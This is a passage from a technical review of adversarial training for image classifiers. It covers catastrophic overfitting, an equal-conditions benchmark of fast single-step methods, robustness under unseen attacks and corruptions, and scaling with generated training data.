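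The reset works only when added to a suitable training method. Pan's base method takes one FGSM step and penalises differences between the raw scores on clean and attacked images, which requires three forward passes per update. With the reset, it scored 50.45% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 27.15% on CIFAR-100, averaged over four runs each. PGD training with weight averaging scored 50.49% and 26.90% in the benchmark.

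The CIFAR-100 score does not show whether the reset works, because none of those runs triggered it. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs without the reset collapsed and none of the four with the reset enabled did, but only one of those four triggered it. Another of the four used a random seed that had collapsed without the reset, but this time it stayed healthy and never triggered the reset. Pan notes that small changes to the code can alter which seeds collapse, and that four healthy runs are statistically compatible with a collapse rate of up to 53%.

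The run that did trigger the reset gives more convincing evidence. With a threshold of 8 points, it recovered and finished at 50.6%. With a threshold of 10, training was identical up to epoch 18, but the reset came an epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated. That run finished at 7.9%. Resetting at epoch 18 without any detection gave 50.0%.

The reset does not fix plain FGSM training, the method on which Pan measured the drift. With the reset, training finished at 38.3%, compared with 37.3% for the benchmark's plain FGSM runs, and with a continuous pull towards the average it finished at 0%. Pan attributes this to plain FGSM pushing the weights persistently in one direction, so that the average eventually follows. This weakens the idea of random drift, because the flat paths and the sudden fall in robustness both come from plain FGSM runs.

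### Which explanations compete

Several of these findings describe the same event at different levels. When curvature makes FGSM overshoot, some images have a lower loss after the attack than before it. The training loss then doesn't reflect the network's new weaknesses, so the weights can move towards a solution without robust features. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the collapse more generally as overfitting to a weak attack and reproduces it with a one-step attack other than FGSM. Lin's thesis connects features and weights. It attributes the collapse to shortcuts that only appear robust and disrupts them by perturbing the weights.

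The feature and trigger accounts differ on what a collapsed network uses to classify FGSM images. Under the feature account, it relies on easily learned signals in the image, and the perturbation has become harmless. In the planted-pattern experiments, perturbations after the collapse looked like noise and did not line up with the patterns. Under the trigger account, the perturbation itself reveals the class. Adding the FGSM perturbation from a dog image to a cat image would help to distinguish the two accounts. If a collapsed network often classified the result as a dog, and far more often than with an equally large perturbation from another cat image, that would favour the trigger account.

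Zhao and colleagues leave open whether class-specific triggers can cause a collapse. A stronger test would extract the component shared within each class and add it to training images at 4/255, where plain FGSM is normally safe. It would need one control with equally large patterns that do not depend on the class, and another that removes the overlap between pattern and photograph, as Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues did.

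Researchers also disagree about where in the network the damage lies. Zhao and colleagues blame a few extreme weights, whereas Pan concluded that the damage is spread widely. When Pan restored the weight tensors that accounted for the top 20% of the change, robust accuracy rose only from 4% to 13%, compared with 41% before the collapse. However, the two tests used different training methods and radii, and a tensor contains many ordinary weights as well as extreme ones. Restoring only the extreme weights in Pan's saved networks would allow a direct comparison.

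It is easier to test whether the weights drift at random or are pulled towards easy features. One could make several copies of a network a few hundred batches before its collapse and continue training each with a different order of images. The copies should move in different directions and collapse at different times if the drift is random, but all move the same way, with clean accuracy rising in each, if there is a pull. The similar timing of Pan's three runs and the seven-point rise in clean accuracy already favour a pull.

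## Fast methods compared under equal conditions

Most of the accuracies and training times given so far come from papers that used different networks, schedules and hardware. In April 2026, Pan and Yao removed most of these differences by training 21 methods with the same code. On CIFAR-10, the best single-step methods came within about half a point of PGD training's accuracy under AutoAttack, in about 40% of the training time. However, the ranking changed on harder datasets, and another 2026 comparison showed that a small architecture change could ruin some of the fast methods.

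### The set-up and its baseline

Pan and Yao trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet they used a PreActResNet-18, which has nearly the same layers in a different order. Every run lasted 100 epochs with the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and image edits, and used only the dataset's own training images. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds and kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images. The perturbation radius was 8/255.

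They report that every method used label smoothing with a factor of 0.4 and weight averaging with a decay of 0.9995. But they list PGD training both with and without averaging, so the plain version must be an exception. Its peak memory use was slightly lower than that of the averaged version on all three datasets, which fits the absence of a second copy of the weights. They do not say whether the plain version used smoothed labels, or how many attack steps PGD training used. PGD training took about 3.5 times as long as plain FGSM training. Counting passes through the network gives a ratio of 4 for seven steps and 5.5 for ten, but fixed overhead would lower both ratios, so the number of steps can't be determined from the timing.

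The table gives CIFAR-10 results for twelve of the methods. The last column divides the training time of averaged PGD by that of each method:

| Method | Clean | AA | Seconds | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, weight averaging | 82.4 | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 7,027 | 1.0 |
| NuAT | 81.0 | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 2,937 | 2.4 |
| LIET | 80.7 | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 2,605 | 2.7 |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.7 | 49.89 ± 0.08 | 2,647 | 2.7 |
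| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.5 | 48.64 ± 0.38 | 1,824 | 3.9 |
| GradAlign | 79.4 | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 5,612 | 1.3 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6 | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 1,941 | 3.6 |
| Free | 75.2 | 44.34 ± 0.17 | 1,979 | 3.6 |
| PGD-AT, plain | 85.4 | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 6,954 | 1.0 |
| Random-start FGSM | 77.7 | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 1,902 | 3.7 |
| Plain FGSM | 69.2 | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 1,996 | 3.5 |
| ELLE | 77.8 | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 2,943 | 2.4 |

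FGSM-PGI starts each attack from perturbations accumulated earlier in training. FGSM-RS-CS modifies random-start FGSM and is designed to make training converge more smoothly. LIET, which Pan, Yao and two colleagues published in 2025, is meant to prevent the collapse by eliminating label information during training. Concern about label information goes back to the label leaking described in 2016.

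NuAT (nuclear-norm adversarial training), a 2021 method from Sriramanan and colleagues, penalises changes in the network's raw scores across a whole batch. Let Z and Z′ be the scores for the clean and attacked images, with one row per image. The objective, as *SORA* gives it, is

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\,\|Z' - Z\|_*$$

where the nuclear norm ‖·‖_* is the sum of the matrix's singular values, its sizes along perpendicular directions. Suppose an attack changes the scores of two images by (1, 0) and (1, 0). The norm is √2, or about 1.41. If the changes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the norm is 2, although the total squared change is the same. NuAT therefore penalises changes more when they point in many different directions. (Pan describes the effect the other way round, as a penalty on changes concentrated in a few directions.)

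### How much time the fast methods save

Under equal conditions, most single-step methods are between 2.3 and 3.9 times as fast as PGD training. This is consistent with the factor of 2.8 that Wong and colleagues measured when PGD also used their fast recipe. The three fast methods closest to PGD in robustness are 2.4 to 2.7 times as fast. N-FGSM is faster than these three but 2.7 points less robust.

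On CIFAR-10, GradAlign took only a fifth less time than PGD training. On Tiny-ImageNet it took 35,944 seconds, 26% longer than PGD, and was less robust. N-FGSM was about as robust as GradAlign on CIFAR-10 and slightly more robust on Tiny-ImageNet. It took less than half as long as GradAlign, so there is little reason to use GradAlign in this setting.

Memory can also be a limit. On Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM-PGI needed 18.6 GB of GPU memory, while LIET reached nearly the same robust accuracy with 4.6 GB.

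### Which PGD baseline?

Pan and Yao concluded that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less computation. That conclusion depends heavily on which version of PGD training they are compared with. Fifteen of the 19 fast methods scored higher than plain PGD training on CIFAR-10, but none scored higher than the averaged version on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET scored 0.11 points higher than averaged PGD, which is less than the variation between seeds.

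Averaged PGD beat plain PGD by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on Tiny-ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 gain looks too large to come from weight averaging alone. Stutz and colleagues measured gains of 1.6 points from averaging on a ResNet-18 with early stopping, and 0.6 points from label smoothing.

The plain baseline also looks weak compared with results from other papers. In *SORA*, a ResNet-18 trained on ten-step PGD reached 46.5% under AutoAttack, two percentage points above the benchmark's plain version, after a much shorter schedule. That comparison followed the recipe of Wong and colleagues, which does not include weight averaging. The averaged version is therefore the fairer baseline for the fast methods, which all used averaging too.

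### Do the rankings carry over?

The next table gives results on the harder datasets and adds three single-step methods with high clean accuracy. GAT, from the group behind NuAT, penalises the Euclidean distance between the clean and attacked outputs. SSAT comes from a theoretical analysis of catastrophic overfitting, and FGSM-PCO treats preventing this overfitting as a two-level optimisation problem.

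| Method | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AA | Tiny-ImageNet clean | Tiny-ImageNet AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, weight averaging | 57.6 | 26.9 | 48.1 | 19.8 |
| LIET | 50.5 | 26.6 | 44.8 | 19.9 |
| FGSM-PGI | 56.6 | 26.3 | 47.9 | 19.6 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 54.8 | 26.2 | 43.6 | 18.7 |
| GradAlign | 54.6 | 25.4 | 45.4 | 17.9 |
| N-FGSM | 53.2 | 24.9 | 47.5 | 18.8 |
| Free | 49.0 | 21.8 | 36.1 | 13.5 |
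| PGD-AT, plain | 59.1 | 21.4 | 51.4 | 17.0 |
| Random-start FGSM | 49.0 | 21.4 | 43.9 | 16.3 |
| ELLE | 47.5 | 21.2 | 43.7 | 18.8 |
| GAT | 65.5 | 22.1 | 57.3 | 11.3 |
| FGSM-PCO | 64.5 | 20.0 | 59.7 | 11.2 |
| SSAT | 66.8 | 18.8 | 59.8 | 11.9 |
| NuAT | 52.6 | 14.4 | 26.6 | 10.2 |

GAT, FGSM-PCO and SSAT have the highest clean accuracy on both datasets, but their robustness is middling at best on CIFAR-100 and very low on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, GAT had looked like one of the best compromises, with 85.1% clean accuracy and 49.2% under AutoAttack. LIET, by contrast, nearly matches averaged PGD under attack on CIFAR-100 but loses seven points of clean accuracy, whereas FGSM-PGI loses only one.

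The rankings are only partly preserved across datasets, although Pan and Yao describe them as broadly preserved. Across all 21 methods, the rank correlation of the AutoAttack scores (1 for an identical order, 0 for no relation) is 0.64 between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 0.42 between CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. These correlations rise to 0.86 and 0.60 without NuAT, which fell from second place on CIFAR-10 to last and second-last on the other two datasets.

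The leading group is more stable, with averaged PGD, LIET, FGSM-PGI and three versions of FGSM-UAP among the top seven on every dataset. FGSM-UAP starts its attack from a single perturbation that fools the network on many images. Pan and Yao themselves developed LIET and the FGSM-UAP methods with colleagues, so the benchmark's settings may favour these methods. This is less of a concern because FGSM-PGI, which comes from another research group, does just as well.

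NuAT's failure on the harder datasets probably comes from the weight on its penalty. The method Pan combined with the reset to averaged weights uses the same penalty, plus a squared difference between the clean and attacked scores. With a nuclear-norm weight of 4, which worked on CIFAR-10, it scored 11.2% on CIFAR-100 and 7.8% on Tiny-ImageNet. Lowering the weight to 1.25 and 1, respectively, raised these scores to 27.15% and 20.47%, above every method in the benchmark. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for PGD training.

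Much of that lead comes from tuning. On CIFAR-100, the nuclear weight of 1 with Pan's original weight on the squared difference gave 26.1%, half a point below LIET. Pan then tried other weights and compared them by AutoAttack accuracy, but used existing results for the benchmark's methods. If Pan compared the weights on the test images, the chosen setting will look slightly better than it is.

### Averaging hides some collapses

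Pan and Yao applied weight averaging and label smoothing to every method. Averaging helps methods that collapse more than others, so it can still favour them, although Pan and Yao say that neither technique can favour any method. Plain FGSM training usually ends with near-zero robust accuracy at 8/255, and it kept its 37.3% on CIFAR-10 only because of the averaged weights. The benchmark is therefore a fair test of complete training recipes, but a poor test of whether a method prevents catastrophic overfitting.

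ELLE's average of 32.46%, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, would fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%, where the rescue failed. By the same calculation, the failed run would still have scored about 37% under 50-step PGD, which suggests gradient masking. Such a network can still be chosen as the checkpoint, because that choice also relies on PGD. Pan found an extreme case in a run without the reset, where held-out accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed at 59% while test accuracy under 50 steps fell to about 26%.

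The benchmark's other strong test, the constraint-relaxation (CR) attack developed by Pan, Yao and colleagues, revealed only part of ELLE's failure. ELLE's accuracy was 39.8% under CR, seven points higher than under AutoAttack. For every other method on CIFAR-10, the accuracies under the two attacks were within 0.2 points of each other.

The benchmark is a preprint, and its results cover only one radius, small images and ResNet-18-sized networks. It does not include BAT, YOPO, LLR or AWP, so the evidence for their advantages still comes from comparisons with less control over the training conditions. Training for 100 epochs may also disadvantage random-start FGSM, which collapses more often in long runs.

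### A comparison across architectures

*SORA* contains another large comparison from 2026, with 15 baselines, six datasets and four architectures. Teymourian and colleagues trained for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and repeated most experiments with three seeds. They had an interest in the outcome because they were also testing their own method. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the standard deviation where it exceeds ten points. SENet-18 is a variant of ResNet-18 that also learns how strongly to weight each internal channel.

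| Training | PreActResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | Wide ResNet-28 | SENet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 42.5 | 14.2 ± 20.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 ± 19.4 |
| NuAT | 45.9 | 18.6 ± 19.2 | 7.1 | 10.5 |
| ELLE | 40.6 | 40.3 | 16.9 ± 17.3 | 40.9 |
| GradAlign | 42.5 | 42.5 | 43.6 | 42.4 |
| N-FGSM | 44.0 | 44.0 | 45.3 | 43.9 |
| SORA | 43.8 | 44.0 | 45.0 | 43.8 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 42.3 | 42.2 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
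| PGD, 10 steps | 46.2 | 46.5 | 47.2 | 46.4 |

NuAT is the best single-step method on the PreActResNet-18 and close to the worst on the other three networks. The ResNet-18 is the same type of network on which NuAT scored 50.1% in the benchmark. Averaging, smoothed labels or the longer schedule could each explain the difference, but nobody has tested them separately. ELLE's training often broke down on the wide network because its penalty grew too large for the computer's number format.

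N-FGSM has the most consistent results. It trails ten-step PGD by 1.9 to 2.5 points here and by 2.7 in the benchmark, even though the recipes differ. It also beats two-step PGD on all four networks, but Teymourian and colleagues ran two-step PGD with steps of 4/255. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, using steps of 8/255 instead raised robust accuracy by three points, so the two-step baseline could probably do better.

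The methods rank differently on the medical images of PathMNIST. With a PreActResNet-18, ten-step PGD scored 50.7% and two-step PGD 40.8%. SORA, the best single-step method, scored 35.5%, ELLE 34.6%, Free training 31.6%, and GradAlign below 1%. The third forward-backward pass of two-step PGD added about five points over SORA.

SORA was not always the best fast method. On Tiny-ImageNet with the wide network, it scored 14.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 16.6% for N-FGSM, though SORA's clean accuracy was six points higher.

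Halving N-FGSM's attack step raised its accuracy under ten-step PGD from 18.8% to 37.1% on PathMNIST but lowered it from 48.7% to 39.8% on CIFAR-10. GradAlign reached at most 8.7% on PathMNIST across five penalty weights.

Teymourian and colleagues argue that a method is no longer fast if it needs a search for settings on every new dataset. In a rough check using the benchmark's CIFAR-10 times, three full runs of N-FGSM take 5,822 seconds and four take 7,763, compared with 7,027 for a single run of averaged PGD. LIET loses its time advantage over averaged PGD by the third run.

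## Other attacks, other datasets and much more data

Comparisons between adversarial training methods mostly rely on one test, AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with L∞ changes of up to 8/255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public ranking of robust networks based on AutoAttack, and its table for this test became the best known. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues, 2021) questioned whether a high score in that table indicates robustness in practice. Later work suggests that it does in part. Networks that do better on the standard test also do better on altered photographs and against closely related attacks, but hardly better against some other kinds of attack. The largest gains since 2020 have come from extra training images, most of them computer-generated.

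### Attacks that training did not cover

Unlike an L∞ limit, an L2 limit lets an attacker concentrate the change on a few pixel values. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an L2 radius of 0.5, an attacker can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 2.3/255 each, or change a single value by about 127/255. The 8/255 limit used in L∞ training allows the first change but not the second. An L1 limit, which applies to the sum of the absolute changes, favours concentrated changes even more.

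In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran the largest study of how robustness carries over, with 706 robust networks and about 60,000 evaluations. In half of the study, they kept the attack the same and changed the images. For CIFAR-10, they used four other image collections with the same classes, and 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five strengths. They attacked all of these at the usual 8/255 and gave the collections and the corruptions equal weight in the average.

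The other half kept the original test images and used six new attacks:

- L∞ changes of up to 12/255
- L2 changes of up to 0.5
- ReColor, which shifts an image's colours
- StAdv, which distorts its shapes by moving pixels around
- PPGD and LPA, which limit the change by LPIPS, an estimate of how different two images look to people

Li and colleagues did not include an L1 attack. For the norm-based tests, they used a method that gives similar results to AutoAttack and is about 32 times as fast. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 scores. The first row is for a network from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), by a different Wang from the one behind BAT.

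| Training | Network | Standard test | Other images | New attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million generated images | WideResNet-70-16 | 70.7 | 44.4 | 35.8 |
| RST + AWP | WideResNet-28-10 | 60.1 | 38.2 | 31.3 |
| RST | WideResNet-28-10 | 59.8 | 36.7 | 31.1 |
| Hypersphere embedding | WideResNet-34-20 | 53.8 | 32.4 | 46.2 |
| Standard, early stopping | WideResNet-34-20 | 53.5 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 52.6 | 31.6 | 26.5 |
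| Random-start FGSM | PreActResNet-18 | 43.3 | 25.3 | 24.8 |

The first number in a WideResNet's name is its depth in layers, and the second is its width relative to a basic network.

AWP kept its small advantage over RST alone, which was 0.3 points on the standard test, 1.5 points on the other images and 0.2 points against the new attacks. Random-start FGSM had the lowest score in every column, but it did not lose an unusual share of its robustness. The published table has no row for LLR or GradAlign. LLR and TRADES have almost the same score on the standard test, so if LLR follows the general trend, it should keep about 32% on the other images.

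Except for hypersphere embedding, every network in the table kept between 55% and 58% of its standard-test score elsewhere. Gains on the standard test are therefore worth less elsewhere, but these figures do not show that they become worth less as networks improve. Li and colleagues concluded that returns do diminish, because the most robust network lost about 30 points and the FGSM network only 18, averaged over both halves of the study. As a share of their original scores, however, the two networks kept almost the same amount, 57% and 58%.

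Robustness depends heavily on the type of attack. A PGD-trained ResNet-18 scored 49.4% on the standard test and averaged 45.5% against the two new norm-based attacks, but only 19.1% against the other four. Across all the networks, the standard test score was a good guide to robustness against other radii and norms, and against ReColor, but a poor one for PPGD and almost useless for LPA and StAdv. A better defence against L∞ changes may therefore do nothing against attacks that bend the image.

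Hypersphere embedding, which normalises a network's features and final weights, is the exception in the table. It rose from 70th place on the standard test to 3rd on the overall average because it scored 46.2% against new attacks. The score could reflect real robustness, but the colour, shape and LPIPS attacks each ran alone, without the gradient-free check that AutoAttack includes. Given what happened to BAT, a black-box version of these attacks would be worth running.

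### Training for several attacks at once

The obvious remedy is to train on more kinds of attack, or on an attack closer to what people notice. Li and colleagues tested several such defences. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains on attacks limited by LPIPS distance. Variation regularisation (VR) penalises large differences between a network's internal features under different perturbations.

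| Training | Network | Clean | Standard test | New norm-based attacks | Other new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | ResNet-18 | 83.4 | 49.4 | 45.5 | 19.1 |
| VR | ResNet-18 | 72.9 | 48.9 | 43.3 | 24.8 |
| L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColor | ResNet-50 | 86.8 | 39.9 | 41.7 | 25.0 |
| PAT | ResNet-50 | 71.6 | 28.6 | 33.1 | 48.4 |
| PAT + VR | ResNet-50 | 72.5 | 29.4 | 33.6 | 55.0 |

None of these defences is best on every measure. PAT gains 29 points against the last group of attacks but loses 21 on the standard test. Part of that gain comes from PPGD and LPA using the same type of limit as PAT's training attack. The network in the third row was trained on StAdv and ReColor, which make up half of the last group, but averaged only 25.0%. Training on a single unusual attack carried over even less, and a network trained only on StAdv scored 0.1% on the standard test.

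The type of network also affects robustness somewhat. Singh, Croce and Hein (NeurIPS 2023) trained modern architectures, including vision transformers, on ImageNet with L∞ attacks. A vision transformer normally starts by cutting an image into separate patches. Replacing that stage with a few overlapping convolutions made networks more robust to L1 and L2 attacks, which they had not trained on.

### Corrupted and unfamiliar photographs

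On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points on the altered and unfamiliar images, but by 30 points for fog, 32 for changed contrast and 38 for CIFAR10-R, a collection of drawings and other renditions of the classes. For most image changes, a linear fit to the scores on the standard images explained over 90% of the variation in scores on the changed ones. The fit was weaker for noise, fog, contrast and CIFAR10-R.

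Without an attack, AWP and fast training again made little difference to how much accuracy fell on altered images. The drop from clean accuracy was 18.4 points for RST with AWP, 18.1 for RST alone, and 18.4 for both TRADES and random-start FGSM. *RobustBench* had already reported linear trends for three image changes, but, according to OODRobustBench's website, from only 39 networks.

Some techniques fail badly on particular corruptions. Helper-based adversarial training, a 2021 method, lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average of 9. Networks trained with AutoAugment had a similar but milder problem. AutoAugment had been among the best remedies for robust overfitting in Stutz and colleagues' experiments, which used only ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs as test images.

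Robustness to corruption does not make a model robust to attacks either. CARD-Deck, then the leading method on RobustBench's corruption table, classified 83.5% of the altered images correctly without an attack. Under attack, it scored 1.0% on the standard images and 0.5% on the altered ones. *Generalist++* (2025), which combines several base learners into one global learner, reports better resistance to unseen corruptions than other adversarial training methods, but those tests did not include attacks.

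Li and colleagues extended their straight lines to a hypothetical network with a perfect score on the standard test. On CIFAR-10, it would score 66% on the other images and 52% against the new attacks. On ImageNet at 4/255, it would score 43% and 52%. Ten more points on the standard test would add only about one point in ImageNet fog. These are long extrapolations, since the best CIFAR-10 network in their table scored 70.7% on the standard test, but they suggest that improving the standard score alone will not solve the problem.

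### Harder datasets

RobustBench's CIFAR-100 results include a check on AWP by another research group. *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (2021) trained a WideResNet-34-10 with and without AWP. With AWP, clean accuracy rose from 60.6% to 63.0%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 29.3% to 31.2%. The 1.9-point gain under AutoAttack is within the range that Wu and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10. The comparison isn't perfect, because the version without AWP used a radius of 0.031, slightly less than 8/255.

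Vision transformers did relatively better on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The largest network from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) ranked 9th on CIFAR-100, at 35.1%, and 44th on CIFAR-10, at 57.6%. It used extra data in both cases, so it is not directly comparable with networks trained only on CIFAR images. Li and colleagues predicted the robustness of several architectures from their standard scores, and a vision transformer did best relative to its prediction.

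Training with linearity penalties becomes slower relative to PGD training on larger images. GradAlign was slower than PGD training on Tiny-ImageNet, and in Pan and Yao's timings ELLE rose from 42% of PGD's training time on CIFAR-10 to 67% on Tiny-ImageNet. N-FGSM stayed just under 30% on both. ELLE's robustness varied little between runs on Tiny-ImageNet, but N-FGSM matched it in less than half the time.

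There is much less evidence from full-size ImageNet. Wong and colleagues tested single-step training at 4/255 and Qin and colleagues tested LLR, but they used different networks and different gradient attacks. Neither group used AutoAttack. There seems to be no controlled comparison of single-step training, AWP and linearity penalties on ImageNet, so their ranking there is unknown.

### From unlabelled photographs to generated images

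RST showed in 2019 that extra unlabelled photographs improve robustness. But suitable photographs are limited, so researchers soon turned to generative models, which learn from a set of images and can then produce any number of new ones. The most successful are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears.

*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) tested which generated images help most. It scored six million images from a diffusion model by how easily a robust classifier could tell each from a real one, then split them by score into ten equal groups. It trained a ResNet-18 adversarially on each group plus the CIFAR-10 training set. The most realistic group gave up to four points more robust accuracy than the least realistic.

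Gowal and colleagues trained on 100 million generated images in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021). Wang's group used better diffusion models in 2023. The next table gives the robust accuracy that RobustBench lists on CIFAR-10 for selected recipes and two architectures. The results with one million generated images come from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021).

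| Extra training images | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| None, Gowal and colleagues (2020) | not listed | 57.1 |
| Real, RST (2019) | 59.5 | not listed |
| Real, RST with AWP (2020) | 60.0 | not listed |
| Real, Gowal and colleagues (2020) | 62.8 | 65.9 |
| 1 million generated (2021) | 60.7 | 64.2 |
| 100 million generated (2021) | 63.4 | 66.1 |
| 20 or 50 million generated (2023) | 67.3 | 70.7 |

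The recipes differ between rows, but extra images clearly helped. On the larger network, real photographs added almost nine points, and 100 million generated images added slightly more. The 2023 network trained on 50 million generated images and gained another 4.6 points. The 2023 result for the smaller network used 20 million images.

More data can also make up for a smaller network and a weaker training method. In 2021, a PreActResNet-18 trained on 100 million generated images reached 58.5%, while a much larger WideResNet-34-10, trained using TRADES with AWP on only CIFAR-10's own images, reached 56.2%.

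### Scaling laws and the record of 2024

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how far this approach could go. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, with 6 to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They measured quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images that is lower for better ones. For data of a fixed quality, they modelled the test loss as

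$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the remaining letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the data grow. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Lower-quality images raise both B and E.

A training run took about 7,822 × N × D operations, compared with the usual estimate of 6 × N × D for a language model. The ten attack steps account for a factor of nine. Most of the rest is probably due to convolutions, which apply each weight at many positions in the image.

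According to the fit, the network and the dataset should grow at nearly the same rate when the generated data is good. With 100 times the computation, the network should be about 9 times as large and the dataset about 11 times as large. By this standard, Wang's group had used too large a network and too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues spent the same computation on a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, and it scored 71.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for the larger network. Halving a network from its best size and training it for longer would raise the computation by only about 10%, which is worthwhile if the network will be used many times.

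The largest network Bartoldson and colleagues trained, a WideResNet-94-16, reached 73.7% robust and 93.7% clean accuracy. Training processed 500 million images, counting repeats, and took over 10²¹ operations. By the same formula, training a network with 53 million weights for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, so the record network needed at least 240 times as many. At the GPU speed they assume elsewhere in the paper, 10²¹ operations would take a single GPU about four weeks. That speed is close to the hardware's peak, so training presumably took more GPU time than this.

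They predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with perfect data. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the record run used. The fit cannot be very reliable that far beyond the data, but the slow rise it predicts is consistent with the small gains from each recent increase in scale.

### A ceiling set by the images

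To find out why the curve levels off, three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the record network. On average, the people labelled about 64% of them correctly. If they also labelled every image that the network got right correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit.

The team judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled class. For 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. An attack on a robust network can evidently turn a picture of one animal into a convincing picture of another.

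Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%. This correction favours the network, because the team looked for invalid images only among its mistakes, and some of the attacked images it classified "correctly" may have been invalid too. The agreement between 90.5% and the predicted limit is also less striking than it seems, because it depends on three members of the research team and a very long extrapolation.

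### What the strongest recipes contain

In April 2026, the 2024 network still led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table at 73.7%. The same network with an added operation that removes small variations from its features came second. It scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the added operation cut its accuracy to 73.1%. RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced, so later attacks can change the order. On CIFAR-100, the 2023 network trained with 50 million generated images led at 42.7%.

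Progress without extra images has been slow. The top CIFAR-10 score without extra real or generated images rose from 57.1% in late 2020 to 58.1% by April 2026. With extra images, it rose from 65.9% to 73.7% over the same period. Out of 99 entries, AWP ranked 33rd with extra data and 56th without, LLR 69th, GradAlign 80th, random-start FGSM 82nd and BAT 93rd, though the fast methods used smaller networks than most entries above them.

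Bartoldson and colleagues followed Wang's group in their record recipe, combining TRADES with ten attack steps, light label smoothing and a running average of the weights with τ = 0.995. They do not list adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) among their settings.

This does not show that AWP would fail to improve the record. The direct evidence that AWP helps less with more data is still its small gain with RST, half a point compared with three for TRADES alone. The gain could plausibly keep shrinking, because AWP mostly counters overfitting, and networks in Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling runs trained on each generated image only about once, so they had little opportunity to memorise it. Testing this would mean training the same network on 1, 10 and 100 million generated images, with and without AWP. AWP's extra pass would add about 9% to the computation, so it would have to improve robustness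 more than 9% more training would.

### Are the generated images too close to the test?

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Rethinking RobustBench* that large generated datasets inflate robustness scores, because a generator that produces many millions of images will by chance produce some that closely resemble test images. They found that generated sets were considerably closer to the CIFAR test images in a network's feature space than the original training images were. The test images that benefited most from generated data were those with the closest matches. Training on only the most similar 1% of the generated images could give about as much robustness as training on all of them.

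The objection applies to most of the leading entries. RobustBench doesn't count generated images as extra data, although it notes how many each network used. Pan and Yao, who both worked on this study, banned such images from their own benchmark partly for this reason.

The 1% result is less conclusive than it sounds because the researchers chose those images by comparing them with the test set, which itself passes on information about the test. The chosen images may also be better in general. In the experiment with ten groups of generated images, those closest to real images in general helped most. Most of the benefit also doesn't require 100 million images. On RobustBench, networks trained with one million generated images scored only two to three points lower than those trained with 100 million, although their recipes differed. A better test would be to remove the 1% of images most similar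 to the test set and train on the rest. If robustness stayed the same, the near-duplicates would not be the cause.

A generator that has learned only from the training set can produce near-copies of test photographs because it has learned what such photographs look like. It should also produce near-copies of new photographs of the same kind, and the robustness would be real for those. The scores would be inflated if the benefit were limited to the original test images.

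Li and colleagues' results allow a rough check, because networks with inflated test scores should lose more than others on altered and unfamiliar images. A WideResNet-70-16 trained with extra real photographs scored 66.0% on the standard test and 42.5% on the altered and unfamiliar images. Another, trained on 100 million generated images, scored 66.2% and 42.7%. Both fell by 23.5 points, so there is no sign in this comparison that generated data inflated the score.

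The 2023 network's improvement carried over less well to other images. It beat the 2021 network by 4.5 points on the standard test but by only 1.7 on the other images, whereas the 2021 network had beaten RST with AWP by 6.1 and 4.5 points respectively. Part of the newest gain may therefore depend on how closely the images resemble the original test set. The difference could also come from the fog, noise and other corruptions included in the average. Separate scores for CIFAR10.1, a set of newly collected photographs in the style of CIFAR-10, would make it easier to tell which explanation is right.

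## Cheaper attacks and weight perturbation in language models

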